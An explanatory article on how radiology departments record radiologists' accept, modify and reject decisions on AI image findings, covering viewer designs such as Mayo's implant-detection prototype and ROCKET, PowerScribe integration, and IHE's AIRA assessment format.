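# How radiologists' decisions on AI image findings are recorded, and what the audit trail is for

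## What does it mean for a radiologist to adjudicate an AI finding?

A radiologist adjudicates an AI finding by deciding whether to accept, modify or reject it. Radiologists are physicians who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images and write the reports that other doctors act on. Many now read images with the help of software that marks suspected abnormalities. An AI finding is a single output of this software, such as a box around a possible lung nodule, a warning that a head scan seems to show bleeding, or a tumour measurement. The radiologist usually makes the final decision about each finding, and sometimes adds an abnormality that the software missed. Some image viewers now store the radiologist's decision.

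### From scanner to signed report

When a patient with a cough needs a chest X-ray, a clinician orders it in the hospital's information system and a technologist takes the images. The X-ray machine sends them in a standard format called DICOM to a router, which forwards them to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), where the hospital stores and displays medical images. The examination then appears on the radiologist's worklist, the queue of unread scans. The radiologist opens it in a viewer, dictates an interpretation into speech-recognition software and signs the text, which goes back to the clinician.

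AI can enter at almost any of these steps, from advice on which examination to order to draft text for the report. AI that looks for findings on the image itself often receives the image from the router. *AI Algorithm Deployment and Utilization* (Erdal, Laugerette and colleagues, 2023) describes such a setup at Mayo Clinic Florida, which used a Siemens chest X-ray program with a research copy of the hospital's systems. The router picked out chest X-rays by their examination codes and sent a copy of each to a gateway, which removed the patient's identity and passed the images to the program in the cloud. When the results came back, the gateway restored the identity, and the router sent the results to the research PACS and to a viewer where a radiologist could accept, reject or edit them. If the program suspected a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), other software could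 send a message that moved the scan up the worklist.

Results were ready within three minutes of an image reaching the gateway. Over five months the program received 22,885 images and returned a result for 97.8% of them. It rejected 501 as unsuitable, for reasons such as the patient's age or the image type, and crashed on two. A result of no finding meant only that the program had detected none of the five conditions it looks for. An X-ray without a mark may therefore be normal, may show an abnormality the program does not cover, or may never have been analysed.

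The last step, getting an AI finding into the report, is often clumsy. According to *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results*, most common detection tools show their findings in a window separate from the reporting software, and radiologists add them to the report by hand. In *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a statement for the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023) expected hybrid reports, with fields that AI fills in beforehand, to become mainstream. They wrote that under current practice the radiologist approves the final report and takes full responsibility for it.

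### What the software puts out, and when the reader sees it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, classifies these programs largely by their output. Its *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) sets out the distinctions. Detection software marks or highlights parts of an image that may reveal an abnormality. It does not replace the radiologist's review, recommend a diagnosis, or prioritize cases in the queue. The FDA classifies software that gives a quantitative measure of disease risk separately, as a diagnostic aid.

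Triage software also has its own regulatory class. Under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces, it alerts clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is waiting, but does not point to a location in the image or remove any case from the queue. Its output is awkward to adjudicate because it flags the whole scan. A radiologist can agree that a flagged head scan shows bleeding, but the flag does not show whether the program reacted to the same spot.

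A measurement, such as a diameter of 7 mm, is seldom simply right or wrong, so a radiologist who disagrees with one will more often correct it than reject it. The federal definition of one kind of measuring software, eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, dates from June 2026 and covers programs that compute quantities from images, along with supporting steps such as outlining an organ. The regulation accordingly lists error metrics and measures of overlap among the ways to test such a program.

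One lesion can have several AI findings. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) writes specifications for exchanging data between hospital systems. Its *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) treats the smallest item that someone can assess as a separate unit. A nodule may be one unit and its longest diameter another, so a radiologist can accept the nodule and change the diameter.

When the radiologist sees the AI output matters as much as its form. In concurrent reading, the radiologist sees the AI findings from the start. With AI as second reader, the radiologist first reads the scan unaided, then turns on the AI findings. Gleeson and colleagues also describe AI as first reader, where the radiologist checks only what the AI found. They noted in 2023 that nobody had yet licensed this for clinical work, and worried that junior doctors on call would do it anyway. In pure triage,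 the AI only sorts the queue, though a radiologist who sees a scan move to the top can infer that the AI flagged it.

The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a mammography screening workflow in which two radiologists read each examination first. If neither sees anything suspicious but the AI flags something, the case goes to an arbitrator.

FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which advises manufacturers on testing detection software, lists the timing of the marks among the factors that may affect how well radiologists read images, along with the marks' number, size, shape, and distance from the abnormality. A decision to accept a mark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when and how the mark appeared.

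### Counting right and wrong marks

Judging whether an AI finding was correct requires a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of the patient's true condition, such as a biopsy, later scans or the judgment of an expert panel. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of which show a nodule according to the reference standard.

| | Nodule present | No nodule | Total |
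|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks a nodule | 80 true positives | 90 false positives | 170 |
| AI marks nothing | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that the program marks, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of normal scans that it does not mark, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of marked scans that are abnormal, here 80 out of 170, or about 47%.

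Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used at a clinic where only 10 in 1,000 patients have a nodule, it will mark 8 true nodules and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value will drop to about 7%. A perfect radiologist would reject more than nine in ten marks there, compared with about half at the first hospital. A high rejection rate on its own is therefore weak evidence that the software has got worse.

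The totals also depend on whether one counts scans or marks. The table counts scans, but programs often put several marks on one image. In the Mayo trial, the software made 21,844 marks for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) on 13,469 images. When counting marks, there is also no obvious way to count true negatives, the places where a program rightly drew no box.

### Adjudication and the three logs

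Adjudication is separate from the classification in this table. "Accepted" means that a radiologist agreed with the AI finding, while "true positive" means that the patient has the abnormality. The two differ whenever the radiologist is wrong. The terminology can obscure this difference, because in IHE's specification the "reference standard" for an assessment is often the radiologist's own judgement, which is much weaker evidence than a biopsy.

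Suppose a program draws a box around a nodule in the right lung and gives its diameter as 7 mm. Dr A opens the scan at 14:10, changes the diameter to 9 mm at 14:12 and signs the report at 14:15. Three kinds of log could record some of this.

The assessment record contains the decision about each AI finding, who made it and when. For example, it might record that Dr A accepted the AI's box around a nodule and changed the diameter from 7 to 9 mm at 14:12. The access log, which is kept for security, records that Dr A opened this patient's scan at 14:10, and perhaps that a clerk sent a copy to another hospital that evening, but it contains nothing about the nodule. The interaction log records behaviour in the viewer, for example that Dr A displayed the AI marks for eleven seconds and held the pointer over the box for two of them.

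Hospital IT staff often use "audit trail" for the access log alone. Here the term covers all three logs, the AI version and the final report, because someone would need all of them to reconstruct the reading. Few of these records are much use for that on their own. For instance, an acceptance recorded without the AI version cannot be used as evidence for or against the current program if the manufacturer has updated it since.

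Every hospital already has the signed report, but it leaves out most of how the radiologist used the AI finding. If it reads "9 mm nodule in the right lung", Dr A may have found the nodule because of the AI's box, or found it first and then noticed that the program had marked it too. The program may have missed it. Dr A may never have opened the separate window for AI findings, or may have signed before they arrived. A report that mentions no nodule is just as ambiguous, because it fits a rejected box, an image without any box and an image that the program did not process. Gleeson and colleagues argue that, for medicolegal reasons, readers of a hybrid report must be able to identify every contribution that did not come from a human. They also ask for meticulous logs of the date and time of AI decisions, and for a way to trace which version of an algorithm contributed.

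### Automation bias and automation neglect

Much of this record-keeping responds to a concern that the radiologist's final decision may not be very independent of the AI. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system, whether it flags something or nothing, when one's own judgment would have been better. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that researchers first described this bias in aviation. They later found it among doctors using decision-support software.

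Automation bias takes two forms, which *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* defines as errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission means following incorrect advice, as when the program boxes a blood vessel and the radiologist reports a nodule. An error of omission means failing to act because no prompt came, as when the program leaves a real nodule unmarked and the radiologist, who would have spotted it alone, passes over it. The joint European and North American statement *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes the second form as failing to notice or disregarding the AI tool's failure, and adds that rapid reading makes it more likely. This form may well be the more serious, because *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. It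 is also harder to record, since there is no box to accept or reject.

Automation neglect is the opposite error, in which a radiologist gives too little weight to a useful automated suggestion. A radiologist who has dismissed forty false boxes in a morning may also dismiss the forty-first, which marks a cancer. The 2026 review of human–AI interaction uses a related term, "algorithmic aversion", for mistrust of the software. But neglect need not involve mistrust, because a reader in a hurry can underweight suggestions from a program they rate highly.

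A single adjudication does not show whether a radiologist accepted an AI mark through sound judgement or automation bias, or rejected one through sound judgement or neglect. The reference standard shows whether the radiologist was right, but identifying automation bias also requires knowing what the same radiologist would have concluded without the AI. This is unknown in concurrent reading, where the radiologist sees the AI marks from the start. Using the AI as a second reader can provide this unaided conclusion if the viewer saves it before showing the marks.

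### What people want the trail for

Hospitals and professional bodies give several somewhat competing reasons for keeping an audit trail. The most common is to check the AI. IHE wants assessments to feed statistics such as the number of rejected findings over time, which might reveal that a program no longer suits the patients or scanners it is used with. The American College of Radiology, the main US professional society for radiologists, runs a registry with a similar aim but different data. According to the College's *First practice parameter for imaging AI* (2026), its Assess-AI service compares AI outputs with labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports, so it doesn't need a record of what the radiologist clicked.

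A second purpose is to improve the software. *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* (Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues, 2020) proposed giving radiologists tools to edit AI results, so that developers could periodically retrain the program on the corrections. IHE warns that radiologists' assessments are of limited use for retraining without a process for making sure they are correct, which its specification does not cover.

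The audit trail can also be used to check radiologists. One version of the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, guidance written by the American College of Radiology and a society for imaging informatics, would let practices monitor whether physicians engage with AI output and how often they override it. The stated aim is to find people who need more training or support, as well as models that perform poorly. This monitoring is sensitive because the same figures could presumably be used in performance reviews.

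The 2026 review finds that liability for harm does not currently pass to the AI system as long as a radiologist or other clinician makes the final decision. So if a cancer turns up a year later at a spot that the program had boxed, the radiologist will have to explain why the report did not mention that spot. A stored rejection with a name and time would prove that someone had considered the box, but without a written reason it would not prove that the radiologist had a good one.

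## How does a viewer capture the radiologist's decision?

A viewer can store only what the radiologist indicates while reading. Some viewers prompt the radiologist to click on every AI finding. Others record only what the radiologist changes, and some display AI results as fixed images that the radiologist cannot respond to. The design determines whether a hospital can later tell a finding that someone rejected from one that nobody looked at.

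*Pre-deployment assessment of an AI model to assist radiologists* (White, Demirer and colleagues, 2022) describes a program from Mayo Clinic in Florida that looks for small electronic implants on chest X-rays, and a viewer in which a radiologist can correct its output. The system was a prototype in 2022, but the group published enough detail to follow a decision from the click to the database.

### Why a missed implant matters before an MRI

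A conventional pacemaker has wires, called leads, that run from a generator in the chest to the heart. Leadless devices have none and are much smaller. Some pace the heart from inside it, while others sit under the skin and record its rhythm. The Mayo program also looks for a pressure sensor in the pulmonary artery, which doctors use to monitor heart failure, and for a capsule in the oesophagus that measures acid reflux.

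An MRI scanner exposes all of these devices to a strong magnetic field and radio waves. The reflux capsule is unsafe in any MRI scanner. Most of the others are "MRI conditional", meaning they pose no known hazard if staff follow specified conditions, which differ between devices. For a leadless pacemaker, a cardiologist usually has to assess the patient and adjust the device before the scan, monitor the patient during it, and restore the settings afterwards. For a rhythm recorder, the MRI technologist's own precautions are enough. Staff therefore need to know whether a patient has a device and which one it is.

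Staff usually find out whether a patient has an implanted device by asking the patient or checking the medical record. Both can fail, especially in an emergency or when another hospital inserted the device. A chest X-ray can also show the device, but devices are easy to confuse with one another and easy to overlook on a blurred or underexposed image. On a view from the front, a pacemaker inside the heart can look much like a recorder under the skin.

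The program works in two stages. One model draws a box around anything that might be a device. The researchers set its probability threshold at 0.00002 because they wanted it to miss nothing. A second model then assigns each box to one of nine device types or discards it. The low threshold produces many false boxes, and the radiologist has to deal with any that the second model doesn't discard.

### Inside the viewer

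The viewer opens in a web browser, so the reading workstation needs no special software. The PACS can launch it through a link containing the accession number, which identifies the examination, so the right X-ray opens without a search. Clinicians can also open it from the electronic medical record. Users log in through single sign-on, with one account that works across hospital systems, which lets the viewer attach a name to each response.

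The browser page uses two data stores. An image cache, built on the DICOM server Orthanc, holds copies of the X-rays for display. An SQL database, a set of linked tables that software can search and count, holds the annotations people draw, the AI's inferences, and the users' responses. The database has to hold both the inference and the response. If the viewer overwrote the AI's label with the radiologist's correction, the database would contain the right label but no record that the AI had got it wrong.

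Suppose the AI has drawn boxes around a reflux capsule, a rhythm recorder and a surgical wire on an X-ray. The capsule is labeled correctly, so the radiologist clicks its box once, and the outline turns from blue to red. The recorder is labeled as the wrong model, so the radiologist picks the right one from a drop-down list. The wire is not a device, so the radiologist leaves its box alone. The outline stays blue, and the viewer counts the AI finding as rejected, which is called passive rejection. The list also has an "other" option for devices that the program missed or cannot identify.

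White and colleagues report that these steps take seconds. Relabelling is the most informative of them because it records both that the program found something real and that it gave the wrong name. A wrong name can affect safety. In three instances across the group's tests, the program labelled a leadless pacemaker as a simple recorder. If nobody had corrected such a label in practice, staff might not have involved a cardiologist before the scan.

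### Two trials with one expert

The first trial used 150 chest X-rays from 2021, of which 100 showed a device and 50 did not. The first-stage model drew 682 boxes, and the second-stage model discarded 446 of them, leaving 236 on display. Of these, 101 marked real devices, which was every device in the set, and the user dismissed the other 135 as false. Most of the boxes a radiologist saw were therefore wrong, even though two-thirds of the X-rays showed a device.

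Half of the false boxes, 68 in all, were labeled as the pulmonary artery pressure sensor, although the set contained only five of these sensors. This device requires more restricted scanning than most of the others. A radiologist who used the program for a while would learn that the label is nearly always wrong, and might well stop looking closely at it.

For the second trial, the group used an updated program and 100 consecutive X-rays that showed a device, taken between February and June 2022. The viewer ran in a test environment next to the clinical PACS, on the same monitor, and the radiologist adjudicated the boxes while reading the X-rays for patient care. To reduce clutter, where several overlapping boxes had the same label, the viewer now showed only the one with the highest probability. This removed between one and 17 redundant boxes from each of 63 X-rays. The program gave the right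 type for 96 of the 101 devices.

This trial left out X-rays on which the radiologist found no device, whether or not the program had drawn false boxes on them. Such X-rays are the great majority in ordinary practice, and a radiologist reading them would have nothing to accept and only false boxes to ignore. The trial therefore tested adjudication under favourable conditions, because every image contained a device. None of the 101 devices was a reflux capsule or a pressure sensor, the two riskiest kinds.

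A cardiothoracic radiologist with 37 years' experience judged the results in both trials. The same radiologist had labelled the images used to develop the program, and the group simplified the display based on this expert's experience. The trials show that the viewer works for someone who knows the devices well and wants to record every decision, but they are poor evidence of what a general radiologist would do near the end of a shift.

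It is unclear how much the system was used after that. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* (Gupta, Erdal and colleagues, 2024), some of whose authors worked on the original project, says that Mayo investigators have deployed the program. It includes a picture of a reflux capsule that a radiologist adjudicated in the viewer, but doesn't give the number of X-rays, users or decisions. The program is not among the 17 in-house algorithms that *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) lists as being in clinical use at Mayo. That list covers one development team's work, so the program may be running elsewhere in the organisation.

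### Devices the program did not know

Three models of rhythm recorder in the first trial were not among the program's nine device types. Regulators had approved all three in 2020, and none appeared in the images used to develop the program. The program put boxes around them but labelled them as Reveal LINQ, a common older recorder.

The usual performance figures would not have shown this problem. The program had found every device, so its sensitivity was 100%. It had also put the new recorders in the right safety category, since they need the same precautions as the old one. The problem appeared only because the expert recognised that the label was wrong and replaced it. Nine of the 14 devices that the program misnamed in that trial were new models. A less knowledgeable reader might have accepted "Reveal LINQ" for all nine, and the database would then have recorded them as correct.

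The group searched X-rays from the following months for more examples, labelled them by hand, and combined them with the trial images. This gave 351 additional X-rays from 219 patients, which the group used to train a version that recognises 12 device types. In the second trial, that version correctly identified all eleven examples of the LUX-Dx, one of the new recorders. The adjudications had shown that the program could not recognise some devices, but adding those devices took a separate round of labelling.

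### When doing nothing counts as rejection

Passive rejection saves clicks, but it makes an untouched box hard to interpret afterwards. The radiologist may have examined the box and decided it was wrong, read the X-ray in the PACS without looking at the viewer, or taken a phone call halfway through and forgotten to come back. In each case, the assessment record shows an AI finding with no response.

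If the program correctly boxes a reflux capsule and a hurried radiologist overlooks it, the database records the capsule the same way as a surgical wire that somebody rightly ignored. If the patient later has an MRI, nobody can tell from the record whether the radiologist saw the box. If developers use the untouched boxes as examples of false alarms, they will train the next version of the program to ignore capsules. And if half the department stops opening the viewer, the apparent rejection rate will rise even though the program has not changed.

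These ambiguities did little harm in the trials, where the only user was there to judge the boxes. In a clinic, other data could resolve some of them. White and colleagues write that their database supports recording all interactions with the system. From such a log, a reviewer could tell that nobody had opened a particular X-ray in the viewer, which would rule out a considered rejection, but not whether someone who had opened it looked at a particular box.

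A simple improvement would be a button that the radiologist presses after reviewing all the boxes on an image. One click would record every untouched box as an explicit rejection, with the radiologist's name and the time. Radiologists could press it out of habit, but it would still separate finished reviews from abandoned ones.

### What other viewers make the radiologist state

In an older design, silence has the opposite meaning. Dikici and colleagues, who first circulated their proposal in 2019, adapted the open-source OHIF viewer so that radiologists could move or delete the marks an AI program had placed on suspected brain metastases, tumours that have spread to the brain from elsewhere. The viewer saves the radiologist's edits to the MongoDB database that holds the marks, and a training server uses that database for the periodic retraining that the group proposed.

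The editable viewer accepts marks by default, because any mark that nobody touches stays in the database as a valid annotation. If the radiologist overlooks a false mark, it is stored as a metastasis, and the program then trains on its own mistake. The Mayo system makes the opposite error when the radiologist overlooks a real device, which it records as a false alarm.

The group did show that false marks fell from 14.2 to 9.12 per patient as the number of annotated scans rose from 93 to 217, with the program set to find 90% of metastases. But the deployment was simulated, and the researchers added data in batches. The result is good evidence that extra expert labels help, and much weaker evidence that corrections radiologists make in passing while they read would do the same.

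In ROCKET, another viewer that Mayo built in-house, the radiologist makes an explicit choice. ROCKET dates from 2021 or earlier and was still in clinical use according to Cook and colleagues' 2026 paper. It displays a program's output, such as an outline of both kidneys with their volumes, beside buttons for accept, rework and reject. An accepted result goes to the PACS, and the radiologist can insert its measurements into the report, which attributes them to AI. "Rework" sends the result to imaging specialists, who correct the outline with other software. This option suits outlines well because they can be mostly right but still need correction, and the radiologist doesn't have to make the correction.

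Even explicit buttons leave some ambiguity. Radiologists often reject a ROCKET result because the images are too noisy to measure, so a count of rejections partly reflects the quality of the scans. They can also use a result without pressing anything, so Cook and colleagues warn that ROCKET's figures may understate use of the AI.

The opposite also happened. One week the team noticed an unexpected jump in decisions on results from a program that measures body composition. A new user wanted the results of a kidney stone program but, misled by the way ROCKET lists results, had been responding to the body composition results as well. The team explained that such clicks can put information into the patient's record, and revised its training material. An acceptance recorded with a name and a time can therefore be a mistake, and the team caught these mistakes only because one person made so many.

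In Microsoft's PowerScribe, which radiologists use to dictate reports, they judge AI findings as text rather than on the image. According to Microsoft's help page *Workflow Integrations*, current in mid-2026, AI findings can enter a report in two ways. With findings review, PowerScribe presents the findings one at a time, and the radiologist accepts or rejects each. Accepted findings go into the report, where the radiologist can still edit or delete them. With direct insertion, PowerScribe adds the findings to the report automatically, and they stay there unless the radiologist changes them.

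The two settings could produce identical reports even when radiologists behaved quite differently. Under findings review, a sentence about a nodule means that someone at least clicked "accept", whereas under direct insertion it may mean only that nobody deleted it before signing. Rejections are even harder to trace because a rejected finding does not appear in the report, so tracing one would require a separate log of the review.

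| Design | How the radiologist accepts | How the radiologist rejects | Result of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo viewer for leadless devices (2022 prototype) | Clicks the box | Ignores the box | Counts as rejection |
| Editable OHIF viewer (2019 proposal) | Leaves the mark in place | Deletes the mark | Mark stays as an annotation |
| ROCKET (in use, 2026) | Presses "accept" | Presses "reject" | No decision on record, though the radiologist may have used the result |
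| PowerScribe findings review (2026) | Presses "accept" | Presses "reject" | Finding stays out of the report |
| PowerScribe direct insertion (2026) | Leaves the text in place | Deletes the text | Text stays in the report |

### How much recording is worth the time

Explicit decisions make a better record, but they take time. The first Mayo trial produced 135 false boxes on 150 X-rays, or 0.9 per image. At that rate, a department that reads 200 chest X-rays a day would face about 180 false boxes, and if each rejection took three seconds, rejecting them all would take nine minutes a day. That is tolerable for one program but would be much less so for a dozen, and this rough estimate leaves out the effect of interrupting a radiologist's concentration.

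Small extra steps can cancel the benefit of a program. Gupta and colleagues describe a tool at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. About three months after installation, a study found that the tool saved radiologists no significant time, most likely because they had to forward each examination to the software by hand.

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey about software that looks for bleeding in the head, 22 of 65 respondents said that reviewing false alerts took more time than the tool was worth. A viewer that also required a click to dismiss each false alert would add to this burden, especially where the software performs worst.

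Reviewing AI-written text can require even more decisions. In the 2026 proof-of-concept study *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists accepted or rejected suggested wording for chest X-ray reports, making almost ten decisions per report. Two accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, while the third accepted 41%. With differences this large, a department's acceptance rate could change simply because a different radiologist is on duty.

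Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* called feedback a "must-have". They wanted to mark an output as correct or incorrect, point to the location of the error, and perhaps add a short comment, all without leaving their normal reading workflow. They were thinking of recurring mistakes, such as a program repeatedly reporting nipple shadows or ECG leads as abnormalities. But radiologists who want to flag an occasional irritating error may not be willing to record every decision, and a log of only those errors would be a biased sample of the program's work.

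Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) found much the same problem in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, for which they interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in 2024. The interviewees had trouble getting colleagues to record AI errors consistently, because it added to their workload. Most commonly, someone checked an AI program by later comparing its results with the signed reports by hand. Most of the interviewees' AI projects had not yet reached full clinical use.

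Explicit adjudication is still far from universal in departments that use AI heavily. Cook and colleagues describe 17 algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Radiologists review the output of four through ROCKET, and imaging specialists check and correct the output of another four. Staff review the results of the remaining nine, but no system captures a formal decision. Anyone who notices an error can file a support ticket.

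Some output formats give the radiologist no way to respond. *Bringing AI to the clinic* (Leiner, Bennink and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform at University Medical Center Utrecht that runs AI programs from different manufacturers. The paper points out that a PDF, or an image with the AI's marks burned into it, is static, whereas an interactive display lets the radiologist give feedback that the platform can store. The platform can also pause a program until a radiologist has validated an intermediate result. This guarantees an explicit decision and makes sense where later calculations depend on that result, such as the outline of an organ, but it would be hard to justify for 180 false boxes a day.

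## What goes into the record, and where is it stored?

Viewers differ in where they store a radiologist's decisions. Mayo's prototype for implanted devices writes them to its own SQL database, while PowerScribe may save only the sentences that end up in the report. A hospital that replaces its viewer may be unable to read the old decisions. It also cannot easily compare two programs if one viewer records a finding the radiologist didn't respond to as rejected and the other records it as accepted. In June 2025 IHE published a common format, AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA), which stores the decisions as DICOM files in the image archive, with the scan they belong to.

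### What a profile does

Two American societies, one for radiology and one for health information technology, founded IHE in 1997, according to *From Vienna to Brussels*, a 2025 IHE-Europe presentation. IHE publishes implementation guides called profiles. Each profile specifies how products from different manufacturers should use existing standards, such as DICOM, for one task, so that one company's viewer can read what another's has written.

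Each profile divides its task into roles and lists the messages that software in each role must be able to send or receive. AIRA has four roles. The radiologist judges the AI findings in software that IHE calls the Quality Note Creator. An archive (usually the PACS) stores the files, an image display shows them, and a reporting program compiles statistics from them. One product can fill several roles.

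An older profile, IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022), covers the step before the radiologist's judgement, which is the subject of AIRA. IHE Catalyst, which lists profiles for testing, describes AIR's scope as the capture, distribution and display of results from image analysis.

The need for AIRA emerged at a 2024 test event in Trieste, where people from nine organisations spent four days connecting eight systems to bring AI results into the reporting of chest and head scans. In the talk *AIGI*, Kämmerer (2025), a manager at the imaging software company VISUS, lists the assessment of AI findings among the gaps the participants identified. His diagrams show that without AIRA, the radiologist signs off the report before it goes to the referring doctor, but the AI results have no sign-off step. With AIRA, the AI results are also signed off and go out with the report.

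The first proposal, *AI Result Approval for Imaging (AIRAI)* (Kämmerer, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024), used the term "approval". The public draft of February 2025 used "assessment" instead, which better suits a record that also holds rejections. IHE issued Revision 1.1, which appears to be the current revision, for trial implementation on 12 June 2025. Manufacturers can build it at this stage, but testing may still lead to changes. In February 2026 IHE's radiology committee kept AIRA at the trial stage with the comment "Too New", and *IHE Radiology Planning Committee Profile Selection 2025* named two other projects for the 2025–2026 working year.

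### Six outcomes and two labels

AIRA has six codes for the outcome of an assessment. The assessor is usually a radiologist, but the profile also allows software assessors.

| Status | Meaning | Does the finding stay in clinical view? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The assessor considers the finding correct | Yes |
| Modified | The assessor changed the finding to make it correct | Yes |
| Added | The assessor added a finding that the AI missed | Yes |
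| Rejected | The assessor considers the finding incorrect | No |
| Unable to assess | The assessor looked but could not tell whether it was correct | Not by default |
| Unassessed | Nobody assessed the finding | Not by default |

The last code addresses the main weakness of passive rejection, because a viewer can store a box that nobody reviewed as "unassessed" and keep "rejected" for boxes that the radiologist dismissed. To tell the two apart, the viewer has to prompt the radiologist or track which findings the radiologist has dealt with.

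Accepted, modified and added findings also carry one of two relevance labels. "Clinically relevant" applies, for example, to a finding that the radiologist used in the report. "Relevant for Q/A analysis" (Q/A stands for quality assurance) means that the finding is correct but doesn't matter for the patient's care. A program might correctly mark a small, harmless scar in the lung that the radiologist has no reason to mention. Without the second label, the scar's absence from the report could look like disagreement with the AI. IHE does not say how to decide what is relevant, so two hospitals may label the same finding differently.

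Another code records whether the assessment is based on one person's review, several people's review, or an automated comparison of the AI findings with what one person had recorded, such as a signed report. Automated comparison allows a hospital to produce assessment records without any radiologist clicking on anything. Anyone using the records later should check this code first, because an "accepted" from an automated comparison shows only that the report and the AI agreed, and the radiologist may never have seen the AI finding.

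### Three steps, and a worked case

AI findings often arrive in a DICOM structured report, a file that holds coded findings and measurements and links them to places on the image. DICOM calls such files objects. When the assessor finishes, the software does three things:

1. It creates a replacement for the AI's original object. The replacement has the same format and contains only the findings that the assessor accepted, modified or added.
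2. It creates an Assessment Status Object, which gives a status for every finding, including the rejected ones.
3. It sends the archive a rejection note, a small file that points to the original object and tells the archive to hide it from clinical use.

The first example in IHE's specification involves a structured report with three findings, and the clinical details here are invented. The program reports a 5 mm nodule in the left lung, a 7 mm nodule in the right lung, and a third "nodule" that is really a blood vessel. Dr A accepts the left nodule, changes the right one to 9 mm, rejects the vessel, and adds a nodule behind the heart that the program missed. The archive then holds the following:

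| Object | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The scan | The images | Anyone with access to the examination |
| Original AI report | Left nodule, right nodule at 7 mm, vessel | Only users with permission to see hidden files |
| Replacement report | Left nodule, right nodule at 9 mm, added nodule | Clinicians who open the examination |
| Assessment Status Object | Four entries, one each for accepted, modified, rejected and added | Viewers and quality software that request it |
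| Rejection note | A pointer to the original AI report | Users tracing a hidden file, if their viewer supports it |

A referring doctor who opens the scan sees three nodules, as in Dr A's report, and no box around the vessel. A quality manager checking how the program performed can start with the Assessment Status Object, which is enough for simple counts.

The change from 7 to 9 mm is harder to recover. The Assessment Status Object records that Dr A modified the right nodule, but contains neither measurement. It references the replacement report, which contains the 9 mm measurement. The 7 mm measurement is only in the hidden original, so if the hospital deletes its hidden files, its records will still show that Dr A corrected the program, but not by how much. The box around the rejected vessel is also only in the original, because the vessel's entry in the Assessment Status Object contains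 just a status and a reference.

The archive hides files without deleting them by offering two network addresses. The ordinary address returns the examination without the hidden files, and the other returns everything. The image display must let the hospital limit the second address to particular users. Quality software needs access to the second address, as does a radiologist who reassesses a scan after a colleague has rejected all the AI findings on it.

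### Hidden does not mean wrong

The rejection note's title, "Rejected for Quality Reasons", is misleading because the software sends a note whenever it replaces an object, even if the radiologist agreed with everything in it. In the specification's second example, the radiologist accepts the only finding in a structured report. The software still has to change a flag in the file from unverified to verified, so it makes a new copy and "rejects" the original. An analyst who counted rejection notes would record this agreement as a rejection. A second code in the note marks it as the outcome of an assessment, but that code is the same whether or not the radiologist agreed.

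Hiding the original report has a more serious effect on findings that nobody assessed. Suppose the program boxes four nodules and the radiologist assesses three before being called away. By default, the replacement report leaves out the fourth and the archive hides the original, so the referring doctor no longer sees the box around the fourth nodule, even if the nodule is real. The Assessment Status Object should list it as unassessed, but only someone who checks that object will know. IHE requires software to have a setting that keeps unassessed findings in the replacement report, which avoids this problem but mixes them with findings a radiologist has confirmed.

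Both kinds of object have a flag that marks them as partial or complete. It could warn readers that an assessment was interrupted, but the profile lets each manufacturer decide how to use it.

### One name for every finding

Several people can contribute to an assessment, but one assessor must take responsibility for the outcome. The profile calls this person the verifying observer and stores their name, their organisation and the time of verification. If someone later reassesses the same findings, the new verifying observer replaces the old one for all findings in the new object.

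If a trainee accepts five nodules at night and a consultant changes the diameter of one in the morning, the current record lists the consultant's name for all five. This matches how radiology departments usually assign responsibility, since the consultant signs the report. But the current record can't show who first accepted a finding, or whether the consultant looked at the other four again. The trainee's version is kept as a hidden file, and the new Assessment Status Object refers back to it, so an investigator with the right access can reconstruct the sequence.

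The verification time also applies to the whole object. AIRA's template has no field for the time of each finding, so if Dr A assesses twelve findings on one scan, the record gives one time for all twelve.

DICOM currently allows only a human to verify a structured report, so an object whose AI findings were assessed by software carries the flag "unverified". "Verified" means only that a named person took responsibility. IHE expects that a machine may be named as the responsible assessor once AI systems are more mature and the law allows it.

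### No severity and no reason

AIRA does not grade rejections by severity. A nipple shadow mistaken for a nodule gets the same rejection code as a brain haemorrhage reported in a healthy patient. IHE lists grading as an open question, noting that severity might interest developers, regulators and hospital quality teams but would not be particularly useful to the physicians reading the images. That is probably true during a shift, but those other groups are the main users of the record once the report is finished, and grading rejections months later would mean reopening every case.

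The template also has no field for the reason behind a decision, and its rules do not allow manufacturers to add one. A radiologist who rejected a box because it marked a vessel can only record that reason elsewhere, such as in the report.

### When silence counts as acceptance

The profile describes two uses for assessments, and an unassessed finding means something different in each. In clinical use, the radiologist selects findings for the report and may leave others without a status. In performance monitoring, the assessor documents only the errors, and every other finding automatically counts as accepted (default acceptance).

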